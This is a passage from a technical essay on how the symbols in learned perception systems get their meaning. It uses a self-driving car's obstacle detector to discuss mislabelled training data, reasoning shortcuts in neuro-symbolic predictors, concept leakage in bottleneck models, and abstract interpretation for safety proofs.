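| Designer's intention | Anything in the lane that the car could hit | Yes, even if the designer never thought of barriers |
| Written requirement | Whatever the wording covers | Yes for "any solid object", no for "vehicles, people and animals" |
| Training loss | Whatever had the label "obstacle" | No |
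| Annotators' labels | What they marked, or what their instructions told them to mark | No if their marks decide, yes if instructions to mark every obstacle decide |
| Planner's use | Anything for which the car must brake | Yes |

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. If the network outputs a probability q that there is an obstacle, a common choice of loss is −ln q when the label is "obstacle" and −ln(1 − q) when it is "clear". Suppose a barrier is mislabelled "clear". The loss is about 3.0 if the network outputs 0.95 and about 0.05 if it outputs 0.05. Detecting the barrier therefore gives a loss nearly sixty times as large as missing it, so training pushes the network towards missing it. If the loss alone determined the network's function, the network would be performing that function correctly when it missed the barrier, even if the car then hit it.

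The labels are less clear-cut because they have a purpose of their own. If the annotators were told to mark every obstacle, they made a mistake by leaving the barriers unmarked, and the network learned to repeat it. But this defence of the labels relies on the instructions, and so on what the designers wanted.

For a safety proof, the planner's use of the detector has to take priority, because the theorem is about collisions and the car can collide with a transparent barrier. This holds even if the written requirement leaves barriers out, in which case a detector can satisfy the requirement while the perception assumption is false. The planner's use also depends partly on the designers, since a program that brakes has the purpose of avoiding collisions only because somebody built it for that.

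The choice also affects test results. In a hypothetical test with 200 obstacles, 10 of them transparent barriers, the detector finds everything except the barriers. It scores 190 out of 190 against labels from the same annotators, who didn't mark the barriers as obstacles, but misses 5% of the obstacles when scored against what the planner needs.

### Functions that come from training

Networks have no evolutionary ancestors, so their states would have no functions if functions came only from natural selection. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that learning with feedback can also stabilise a function, as can the persistence of an organism. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on his theory to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large networks develop similar internal structures because they increasingly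 approximate the same reality.

Landau and Keren object that similarity between networks does not determine what their states represent. Two detectors might have very similar internal states and both fail to respond to transparent barriers because both sets of annotators overlooked them. Researchers could not tell from the similarity whether this was an error. Landau and Keren suggest asking what task a state serves and which later parts of the system use it. Researchers can investigate these questions by tracing how a network's components affect one another.

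Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply similar ideas to language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of Harnad's symbols. They ask whether these vectors can be about anything independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: connections to the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to a partner in conversation, and to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem. Harnad's solution connects symbols to sensory representations, but these also need grounding, so, by their argument, adding a camera to a system does not ground its symbols.

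Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that referential grounding requires a causal connection to the world, which may be indirect, and a history of learning or selection that gives the system a function concerning the world. The function of predicting the next word concerns only text. But developers often train language models further with human ratings, and if the raters reward true answers, success depends on facts about the world. They conclude that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements.

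The barrier raises a problem for this argument. Raters reward answers they believe are true, just as annotators mark the obstacles they notice. If the raters share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it, and one could say the model's function is to agree with the raters. Someone might reply that the raters were trying to reward truth, but that reply relies on the raters' purpose, as with the annotators' instructions. Feedback can give a network a function that concerns the world, but apparently only with help from the intentions of the people who provide it.

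The best-known objection to historical theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of him created by a freak accident in a swamp. Swampman talks and behaves like Davidson, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on these theories his states are neither true nor false. Many people find this absurd. Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact replica of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" does not move. He argued that nobody could call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from feedback.

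Something similar could happen to a network. When a manufacturer copies trained weights (the network's numerical parameters) into 10,000 cars, each copy inherits the original's history. But suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights. The network would give the same outputs, and any proof about how the outputs depend on the images would still hold, since it depends only on the weights. On a strictly historical theory, though, this network would make no error when it missed a mattress. If its weights were fixed, it also could not acquire a function by learning.

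This matters little in engineering, because the network gets a function from its designers and from the planner as soon as the designers install it. A more realistic worry is that a company downloads weights without any record of the training. These weights have a history, but the company doesn't know which objects the annotators overlooked, so it has less idea which obstacles the detector will miss.

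### Knowing what counts as an error

A thing's function determines what counts as an error, but the thing may rarely perform that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has the function of representing something. Prey animals may often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm harms them much less than failing to detect a real predator. Millikan's theory likewise requires only that a state was correct often enough for its consumer to benefit.

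A detector can serve its function even if it is very seldom right. Suppose a beaver loses one unit of feeding time by diving, but saves the equivalent of 100 units when a predator really is near. Diving at every tail slap is then worthwhile if more than 1% of slaps are genuine warnings, so a slap could mean danger even if 98 out of 100 were false alarms. Misses are also compatible with the function, since a colony whose lookouts noticed only one predator in five would still do better than a colony with no lookouts.

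A detector that misses half of all obstacles can have the same function as one that misses none, and its symbol can have the same meaning. But a single miss violates the perception assumption that the planner's proof depends on.

Cappelen and Dever are sceptical of the proposal to set meaning aside and treat the output of a stop-sign detector simply as evidence. Training shows only that the network responds to some property, S, that most of the positive examples have and most of the negative ones lack. S may be too complicated for anyone to describe, and nothing in the training guarantees that it will correlate with stop signs in new photographs. Two networks trained on the same data can classify new cases differently, which suggests that they respond to different properties. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a theory of evidence that could handle these problems would be close to a theory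 of content.

The beaver example counts against that conjecture, since someone could know exactly what a tail slap means without knowing how often it is right. The difficulty about S also remains after the designers settle what "obstacle_ahead" means. If they decide that it covers transparent barriers, each one the network fails to detect counts as a miss, but the network detects no more of them than before.

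## Symbols that acquire the wrong meaning in training

In the examples so far, annotators labelled each training image with the symbol the network had to produce. Such labels are expensive because somebody has to mark every obstacle, pedestrian and traffic light. Recording when a human driver stopped costs much less. Developers of neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules, therefore usually train on the final decision alone and expect the rules to give the intermediate symbols their meaning.

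Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview from July 2026, call a system of this kind a neuro-symbolic predictor. Its first part, the concept extractor, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to concepts, which are human-named variables such as "pedestrian" and "red_light". Its second part is a fixed rule layer, β, which computes the final label from the concepts. In one common design, the probability of a label y for an image x is the total probability of all the concept states c that lead to it:

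P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and an image shows a red light and an empty road. The extractor gives "red_light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the two are treated as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. The driver did stop, so the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. Swapping the two probabilities would give the same loss, so training has no tendency to correct an extractor that confuses the two symbols.

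### Counting the maps that fit the rule

A reasoning shortcut is an assignment of concepts that gives correct final answers while the concepts have unintended meanings. Let c be the true state of the concepts in a scene and α(c) the state that the extractor reports. The final answers are all correct if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c that occurs in training. The intended map is α(c) = c, and any other map that satisfies the equation is a shortcut.

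The two concepts in the stopping rule have four states: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the true state to the reported one. The car may go only in the "neither" state, so the extractor must report that state correctly. It can report any of the other three states as any other among them, or correctly, because all three lead to "stop". This gives 3³ = 27 maps that fit the labels perfectly, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another reports every reason for stopping as a red light.

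The count assumes that all four states occur in the training images and that the network can learn any of the maps. It also assumes that each image clearly shows one state and that the labels contain no mistakes. Steam plumes and mattresses are not among the concepts, so the 26 do not include confusions with them.

A few training images of mattresses would have been enough to distinguish the two meanings for the detector that learned "vehicle". Here, the training set already contains every combination of pedestrians and red lights, so all 27 maps would fit more images of the same kind equally well.

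### A later rule that separates the concepts

The confusion is harmless as long as the car uses only this rule. Marconato and colleagues show the danger by reusing the extractor in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the extractor swaps the two concepts, it labels a pedestrian as a red light, and an ambulance in an emergency does not stop for the pedestrian.

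Of the 27 maps, 15 would sooner or later cause this, because they map some scene with a pedestrian to "red light only". Another 8 never do, but they make the ambulance wait at every red light, even when the road is empty. Only 4 maps produce the right action every time.

A second task can rule out the other 23 maps during training. Suppose the car also learns when to sound a warning for pedestrians, so that a second label shows whether one is present. "Red light only" is now the only state with "stop" and no warning, so the extractor has to report it correctly. It can still report "pedestrian only" and "both" as either of those two states, which leaves 2² = 4 maps, the same four that are safe for the ambulance. In all of them "pedestrian" is correct, but "red_light" may be wrong when a pedestrian is present.

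### What labels can teach about concepts

These counts are instances of a general non-identifiability result. If the rule layer gives two concept states the same label, more than one extractor predicts the labels optimally, even with unlimited data. Architecture makes little difference. Marconato and colleagues compare four families of neuro-symbolic predictor, including some that use the rules only as a penalty during training. All four have the same shortcuts of the kind counted here, because they apply the rule in the same way when the extractor is certain.

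The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the states that occur in training, the loss, and what the network is able to learn. If the rule gave every concept state its own label, there would be no shortcuts. If no training image showed both a pedestrian and a red light, the extractor could map that state to any of the four, and the number of fitting maps would rise from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Adding a penalty to the loss can exclude some maps. If one network saw only the traffic lights and another only the road, neither could confuse the two, and only the intended map would fit.

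Yang and colleagues (2024), whose theorem the overview explains, proved that a very low error on the labels does not in general limit the error on the concepts. They measure a rule by how many concept states an average label excludes. "Go" excludes three of the four states and "stop" excludes one, so if half the labels are "stop", the average is two. The highest possible average is three, when each label leaves a single state. If the average is below the maximum and the network can represent any map, an extractor can have zero loss on the labels and an arbitrarily high loss on the concepts, because the loss on the concepts grows without limit as the extractor becomes certain of a wrong state.

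Some positive results hold under stronger conditions. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that if the number of shortcuts is zero, every extractor that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts. Their proof requires confidence in the label to fall when an extractor splits its probability between two states with different labels. Probabilistic rule layers meet this condition, but some fuzzy-logic layers do not.

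Wang and colleagues (2023) studied inputs made of k separate items, such as two handwritten digits, that the same extractor processes one at a time. They showed that the concept error shrinks towards zero along with the label error if the rule gives a different label for each value when all k items have that value. Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 are all different. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, does not, because 0 and 0 give the same result as 1 and 1. An extractor that swaps 0 and 1 would then get every label right and every concept wrong. Even for addition, the number of training examples the guarantee requires grows slightly faster than 1/εᵏ as the permitted concept error ε shrinks. For pairs of digits, reducing ε from 10% to 1% requires more than 100 times as many examples.

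The problem is worse if the system learns the rule as well as the concepts. Suppose the label is 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. It would get every training example right but answer −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

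### Checking a task before training

Since shortcuts depend on the rules, engineers can look for them before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a program to search for every map that satisfies the rules. In their simplest example, a network has four outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and last digits add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. If each output stands for a different digit, eight maps fit.

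Deciding whether the intended map is the only one is coNP-complete when the rules are explicit and the maps are one-to-one. A program can verify a shortcut quickly once it has found one. Showing that there are none may require excluding an enormous number of maps, and no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts is also hard in the worst case.

Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have shortcuts even when exchanging any two concepts breaks its rules, so the simpler check of testing each pair can miss them. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each is one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two digits breaks the rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy it as well as (0, 1, 2) does.

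Some practical checks are fast despite the worst-case results. On eight tasks from rsbench, a public collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, the program took less than a second per task, although it stopped after 10,000 maps. It found 2 shortcuts in MNIST-Half, a task of adding handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and 35 in another digit task, MNIST-EvenOdd. Restricting the search to one-to-one maps reduced these numbers to 0 and 1. In BDD-OIA, a driving task with dashcam images and 21 outputs in this encoding, the program reached the limit of 10,000 with or without this restriction.

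The same program can repair a task by specifying the meaning of one output at a time. MNIST-Half needed only one output specified, while BDD-OIA needed all 21, so its rules did almost nothing to determine the meanings. These results probably overstate the problem, because Takemura and colleagues represented the driving tasks by at most eight synthetic examples, and a full training set may exclude more maps. They also report that the repair never succeeded on a second driving task with 21 outputs. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, since specifying all 21 would leave only the intended map.

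### Perfect labels with wrong concepts

Digit addition is the clearest example of how a system can get sums right while misreading the digits. Suppose the training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, with the digits on the left given as images. The extractor could read the image of a 2 as 4, a 3 as 1, a 4 as 3 and a 5 as 6. Both sums would still come out right (3 + 6 and 4 + 1), although every digit is wrong. In all, 60 readings fit these two sums. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 to the training set leaves only the correct reading.

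The table gives the accuracy of this shortcut and three others, calculated from the maps by assuming that every digit or state is equally common.

| Task | What the extractor reports | Labels correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit sums | 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3, 5 as 6 | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST-Half | 2 as 3, 3 as 2, 4 as 3 | 100% | 40% |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | 100% | 0% |
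| Stopping rule | Pedestrians and red lights exchanged | 100% | 50% |

An ordinary test set, with the same kinds of example as the training set, would reveal none of these errors, but a new combination might. For example, the training pairs in MNIST-Half never include 3 + 4, and this extractor would answer 5 instead of 7.

Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which ordinary training produced such shortcuts. In experiments on BDD-OIA, for example, predictors confused pedestrians with red lights while predicting the car's action accurately. They add that it is difficult to estimate how common the problem is outside benchmarks. If a task permits 26 shortcuts, they are not necessarily each as likely as the intended map, because some maps may be easier for a network to learn.

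### Remedies and their price

For the stopping rule, the effect of four remedies is easy to calculate.

| Remedy | Cost | What it achieves | Maps left of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the concepts | People annotate pedestrians and red lights | Excludes every shortcut if the labels cover every combination | 1 |
| A second task that reveals pedestrians | Labels for that task | Excludes maps that contradict the new labels | 4 |
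| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | A second network and more training | Excludes maps that merge different states | 6 |
| An ensemble of extractors | Usually 5 to 10 extractors | Excludes nothing, but shows which concepts are in doubt | 27 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but the condition about combinations is hard to meet. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. A few labels are enough only if developers can assume that each output means the same thing in every scene. In the example with four outputs and eight maps, learning what the first output stands for leaves two possible maps, and learning what the second stands for leaves one. The labels also have to be correct, which was the difficulty with the transparent barriers. Even correct labels do not prevent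 a concept from encoding information beyond what its name describes.

How much an additional task helps depends on which wrong readings its labels rule out. For the two digit sums, a label that shows whether the first digit is greater than the second reduces the 60 readings to 15. Adding the products, 20 and 6, instead leaves four readings, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Using both the products and the comparison leaves only the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues write that the products would be enough, which is not quite right for these two examples.

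**Reconstruction.** A second network tries to rebuild the image from the reported concepts, which is impossible if the extractor reports two different digits as the same one. This reduces the 60 readings to 36. Reconstruction cannot exclude a shortcut that only swaps names, such as pedestrians for red lights and vice versa, because the second network can learn the swapped names too. Road scenes are also much harder to rebuild than digits, and the method may need to know where each object is in the image.

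The bears method trains an ensemble of extractors, with a loss term that pushes them toward different shortcuts, and averages their outputs. Suppose one extractor identifies a pedestrian correctly and another classifies the same pedestrian as a red light. Both outputs lead to "stop" with certainty, so the average does too, but it gives "pedestrian" and "red_light" a probability of only 0.5 each. The user can then see that the label "stop" is reliable but the concepts behind it are not.

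When either of two concepts requires stopping, a single network with independent outputs can't be unsure which one is present and still be certain of "stop". If it gave each concept a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither would be 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Training penalises that, so such networks tend to be confident even about badly grounded concepts. Disagreement among the extractors in an ensemble can also guide annotators to the concepts that most need labels. Agreement is weaker evidence of correct grounding, because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

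According to the overview, researchers have tried four strategies on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts. Concept labels did prevent them all in simpler benchmarks of digits and shapes. The overview lists reconstruction and training on several tasks as untested on BDD-OIA.

Rewriting the rules needs no annotation. If the designers add a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once, the extractor can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. But this works only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights. There may also be no suitable rule to add, since designers cannot, for example, change the rules of addition to make digits easier to identify.

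### What a proof over concepts covers

Many neuro-symbolic predictors guarantee that their final answer agrees with the rules, given the concepts they report. This guarantee holds even when a shortcut makes those concepts wrong, so it doesn't reveal the error.

The same holds for a proof whose definitions come from the trained extractor. Suppose engineers prove that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency while "pedestrian" is true. If the extractor has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", the proof is still valid, but on the road it means that the ambulance never drives through a red light in an emergency.

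The car that must brake within 30 m can fail the same way. Suppose its makers train an extractor on drivers' decisions with the rule "brake if there is an obstacle or a red light". The extractor learns to report stalled vehicles as red lights, yet passes every test of braking because the rule treats both the same. The makers then connect it to a verified planner that brakes at once for "obstacle_ahead" but plans to stop at the line for a red light. If a lorry stands 25 m ahead and the line is 60 m ahead, a planner that starts its 30 m stop as late as possible will hit the lorry at 15 m/s, before it starts braking. The theorem about obstacles does not cover this case, because the perception assumption is false.

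Some properties hold even if the network confuses the concepts. "The car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is true of the road under all 27 maps, because none of them changes whether at least one of the two is present. "The ambulance stops if there is a pedestrian" is true only under the 12 maps that always report a pedestrian when there is one, including the 4 left by the second task. Engineers can therefore test a property against every map that fits the training labels, and need further evidence about the concepts only where some map would make it false. This test covers only confusions among the listed concepts, in a network that has fitted its labels perfectly, so it would not catch the error if the network reported a road with a mattress on it as empty.

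## Extra information carried by human-named variables

Even when concept labels have ruled out every reasoning shortcut, a network's output can carry more information than the concept's name describes, which researchers call leakage. A component that uses this extra information may behave in ways that a verified planner's proof about the named symbols doesn't cover.

Most work on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived from earlier work. A first network g turns an image x into one score for each named concept, and a second network f computes the final answer from those scores alone:

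ŷ = f(g(x))

Unlike the predictors with a fixed rule layer, this design learns f from data, and its training set includes the correct value of every concept. Koh and colleagues used it to grade arthritis from knee X-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of birds through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Their bird models got about 3% of the attributes wrong. The best model misidentified 20% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but a person can correct the design's concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score, and f then recomputes the grade.

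Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce the loss on the final answer plus the loss on the concepts multiplied by λ, a number the developers choose.

### Rain in the second decimal

Suppose the car's detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means "obstacle". For a stalled lorry it outputs 0.71 in dry weather and 0.74 in rain. Both scores correctly indicate an obstacle, so the detector's accuracy is 100%. But if a second network learns from human drivers, who brake hard on dry roads and gently on wet ones, it can use the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 to choose how hard to brake.

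Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted one, y is the output and H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. If it rains in half of the scenes with an obstacle, knowing only that there is an obstacle leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether braking is hard or gentle, the same as for a coin toss. The score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the score were 0.74 in only 90% of the wet scenes and also in 10% of the dry ones, the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

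Joint training encourages the network to encode extra information, such as whether it is raining, in the value of a named variable. With the usual cross-entropy loss, outputting 0.71 instead of 0.74 for an obstacle that is present raises the concept loss by about 0.04. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to 0.01 for their bird-classification task, which would reduce this increase to 0.0004. If the difference between the two values signals rain, the loss on the braking decision falls from 0.69 (ln 2) to almost nothing, a reduction more than a thousand times as large as the weighted increase.

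### The first evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found signs of leakage in X-ray models trained with only one concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. The errors of sequential models were mostly much closer to those obtained from the true concepts, which suggested that training g without reference to the final task would prevent the leakage.

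Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's scores for human-named concepts can carry information beyond those concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to judge from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. If the scores had conveyed only those constant answers, the second network could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network was never given odd or even labels. Its scores depended on how far each image lay from the boundary it had learned for a concept, and that distance differs between digits.

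Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of an image concept predictors use. Their saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". The researchers warned that such maps may not suit these models. However, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models could predict a bird's bill length even when the bill was not visible.

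The labels are a likely cause. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having black wings. A network trained this way can recognise the species and infer the attributes from it. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation with chest X-rays. Models used distinct features for different concepts when the labels described individual images, but almost the same features for all concepts when every image in a class had the same labels. A car's detector might likewise learn to recognise a stretch of road instead of an obstacle if its makers applied the label "obstacle" to whole recordings and not to individual images.

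### Why there may be no bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In principle, a single score with enough decimal places could encode the whole image.

They measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about features that no concept named, beyond what the true concepts revealed. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, the reduction was 28% for a feature that helped with the task, compared with 35% in an ordinary network, and 7% even for a feature irrelevant to the task. The formula I(y; ĉ | c) would not measure such irrelevant information. If drivers braked equally hard in all weather, the leakage about braking would be zero, but the detector's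 score would still reveal the rain to any other component that used it.

The remedy proposed by Almudévar and colleagues penalises a score for differing from a fixed value assigned to its concept, so 0.71 and 0.74 would both move towards the same number. Its strongest setting removed all the measured extra information on MPI3D. Accuracy at the task, recognising an object's shape, fell from 99.9% to 25% because the named concepts contain little information about shape. They regard this fall as a sign that the method works. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the reduction in uncertainty fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

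*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(y; ĉ | c) by training one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimate is the difference between their average losses. In tests, mainly on artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend. A few were below zero, though the true value cannot be negative. A low estimate is weak evidence that there is no leakage, since the second classifier may have failed to find the extra information in the scores.

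Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method can show where the leakage occurs. They build a decision tree from yes-or-no questions about the true concepts, then check whether questions about the scores can divide the remaining cases further. For the car, the question "is the score above 0.72?" would appear under "obstacle: yes", and an engineer could compare the images that score above and below that threshold.

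### Rounding the scores

A simpler remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the original scores soft concepts. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues repeated the digit experiment in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), this time with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Soft concepts gave 67% accuracy and hard ones 50.5%, which is about chance.

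A hard concept can leak only through its mistakes, because a ĉ that is always right equals c and adds nothing to it. Suppose the detector misses 4% of obstacles in rain and none in dry weather. Every miss then indicates rain, and the leakage is about 0.02 bits instead of 1. A component that receives only this symbol cannot distinguish a miss from a clear road. But if it also receives "vehicle_ahead" from a more reliable detector, it can treat a disagreement between the two as a sign of rain.

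A long list of hard concepts can also reveal more than intended. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of digits at random into "yes" and "no" groups, using planes through the space of pixel values. With one of these meaningless concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even with 56% accuracy. With 100, accuracy rose to 78%, and with soft versions of the same 100, it reached 92%. If the yes-or-no values are correct, the formula counts none of this as leakage, even though together they describe the image in considerable detail.

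Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept indicated the class. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft concepts and 52% with hard ones. As a compromise, they ran the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the yes-or-no votes. This gave 95% on that dataset and stayed at chance on the digits. Averaging the scores without rounding them gave 65% on the digits, so it preserved most of the leakage. The averaged votes are still fractions, so they may still leak information.

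### Concepts labelled by other models

Expert labels are expensive, so some developers use labels from vision-language models (networks trained on both images and text) instead. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with expert ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* For birds, the best labelling model found 90% of the attributes present, and 97% of those it reported were correct. For artificial images of simple coloured objects, CLIP, the best model overall, found 30% of the attributes present, and 32% of those it reported were correct. Debole and colleagues suggest that these images were too unlike the models' training data. If so, labels may be least reliable for unusual scenes, such as a mattress on a motorway.

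A system could answer well even when it predicted concepts poorly. On the artificial images, one system trained with CLIP's help scored 0.96 out of 1 for its final answers, close to the 0.99 of a system trained on expert labels. Its concept score was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the expert-labelled system. To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues predicted the answer from the least relevant concepts first, added the others one at a time, and recorded how much better the predicted concepts did than the true ones. The leakage score was 0.64 for the CLIP-based system and 0.18 for the expert-labelled one.

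Machine labels did not always increase leakage. On the bird data, the systems with machine labels had leakage scores of 0.01 or 0.02, while the one with expert labels scored 0.10. Debole and colleagues chose labelling models that took little compute to run and thought larger ones might do better. But better labels would not eliminate leakage, since it also occurred with expert labels.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

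*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept that a task requires, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In the paper's experiments, a classifier that used only 22 named attributes identified 48% of birds correctly. Another that also had 500 unnamed outputs identified 73% and predicted the 22 attributes about as well as the first.

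He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the scores and any unnamed outputs must preserve the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack. Second, the information about each concept must be in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. A car with one output for obstacles and an unnamed output that responds to rain could meet both conditions, because correcting the obstacle output would not change the unnamed one. The detector that encodes rain in the second decimal of its obstacle score fails the second condition.

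Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models barely improved when he corrected their concepts. He fixed this by adding a loss term that penalizes wrong answers after every concept is set to its true value. He accepts that leakage may carry misleading correlations that fail in new conditions, but considers this a general problem of neural networks.

His argument is convincing where the aim is accuracy, and the missing information can matter for the car. If rain reduces its braking from 5 to 3 m/s², it needs 7.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 45 m to stop instead of 30 m. But designers can account for this in a safety proof only if they add a symbol such as "wet_road", with its own perception assumption, and require the detector to report obstacles at 45 m. Adding such symbols is easier than listing everything that identifies a bird, because designers need only the conditions used in the proof.

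### Scores, symbols and the planner's proof

The theorem about the car assumes a controller that brakes at 5 m/s² whenever "obstacle_ahead" is true. A controller that adjusts its braking according to the raw score needs a different proof. Suppose engineers fit a new camera, and the score for a lorry in dry weather rises from 0.71 to 0.74. The symbol is still true, so the perception assumption holds and tests of the detector's accuracy show no change. But the controller now treats the dry road as wet and brakes at 3 m/s². If the lorry is 30 m away and the car brakes over the last 22.5 m, it hits the lorry at √(15² − 2 × 3 × 22.5) = √90, or about 9.5 m/s.

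Engineers can still use the score where the theorem allows more than one action. For example, a component could slow the car when the score approaches 0.5, as long as the car still brakes fully once the symbol is true.

Correcting a score by hand can cause the same problem. If a remote operator sees a lorry that the detector has missed, the operator's software has to choose a number to enter as the correction. Almudévar and colleagues explain that the usual choice for "yes" is the 95th percentile of the scores the network produces. If that is 0.74, the component will brake gently for every corrected obstacle, even on a dry road. In their experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of standard concept bottleneck models, although Koh and colleagues had found that corrections substantially improved accuracy. If the planner receives only true or false, a correction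 has the same effect as a correct detection, and the proof covers both.

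## Perception as an abstraction of the world

A planner that receives only true or false for "obstacle in the lane within 30 m" treats the road as having two states. People who verify programs also replace a huge number of detailed states with a few symbolic ones, and they have an exact condition for when this is safe. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this method, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes it as a general way to prove computing systems correct by approximating their semantics, a mathematical definition of everything they can do. The approximation is necessary because a program's full semantics is not computable (Cousot, 2000).

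A verifier checking a program that divides by x + y might record only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. Each label is an abstract state that stands for a set of concrete states, as "positive" stands for 1, 2, 3 and so on. The abstraction function maps the concrete states to these labels. If x is positive and y is negative, their sum could have any sign, so the abstract program has to allow all three labels, and the verifier warns of a possible division by zero. The warning may be false, because the real program might never run with values that sum to zero, such as x = 5 and y = −5. But the abstraction is sound, meaning that the abstract program includes every behaviour of the real one. The verifier therefore never misses a real division by zero, and whatever it proves about the abstract program also holds for the real program.

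Verifiers can prove that an abstraction is sound because the concrete system is also formally defined. In Java, the sum of two large positive integers can be negative, because the true result does not fit in the available bits. An abstraction in which two positive integers always have a positive sum is therefore unsound, and a verifier can prove this from the definition of the language.

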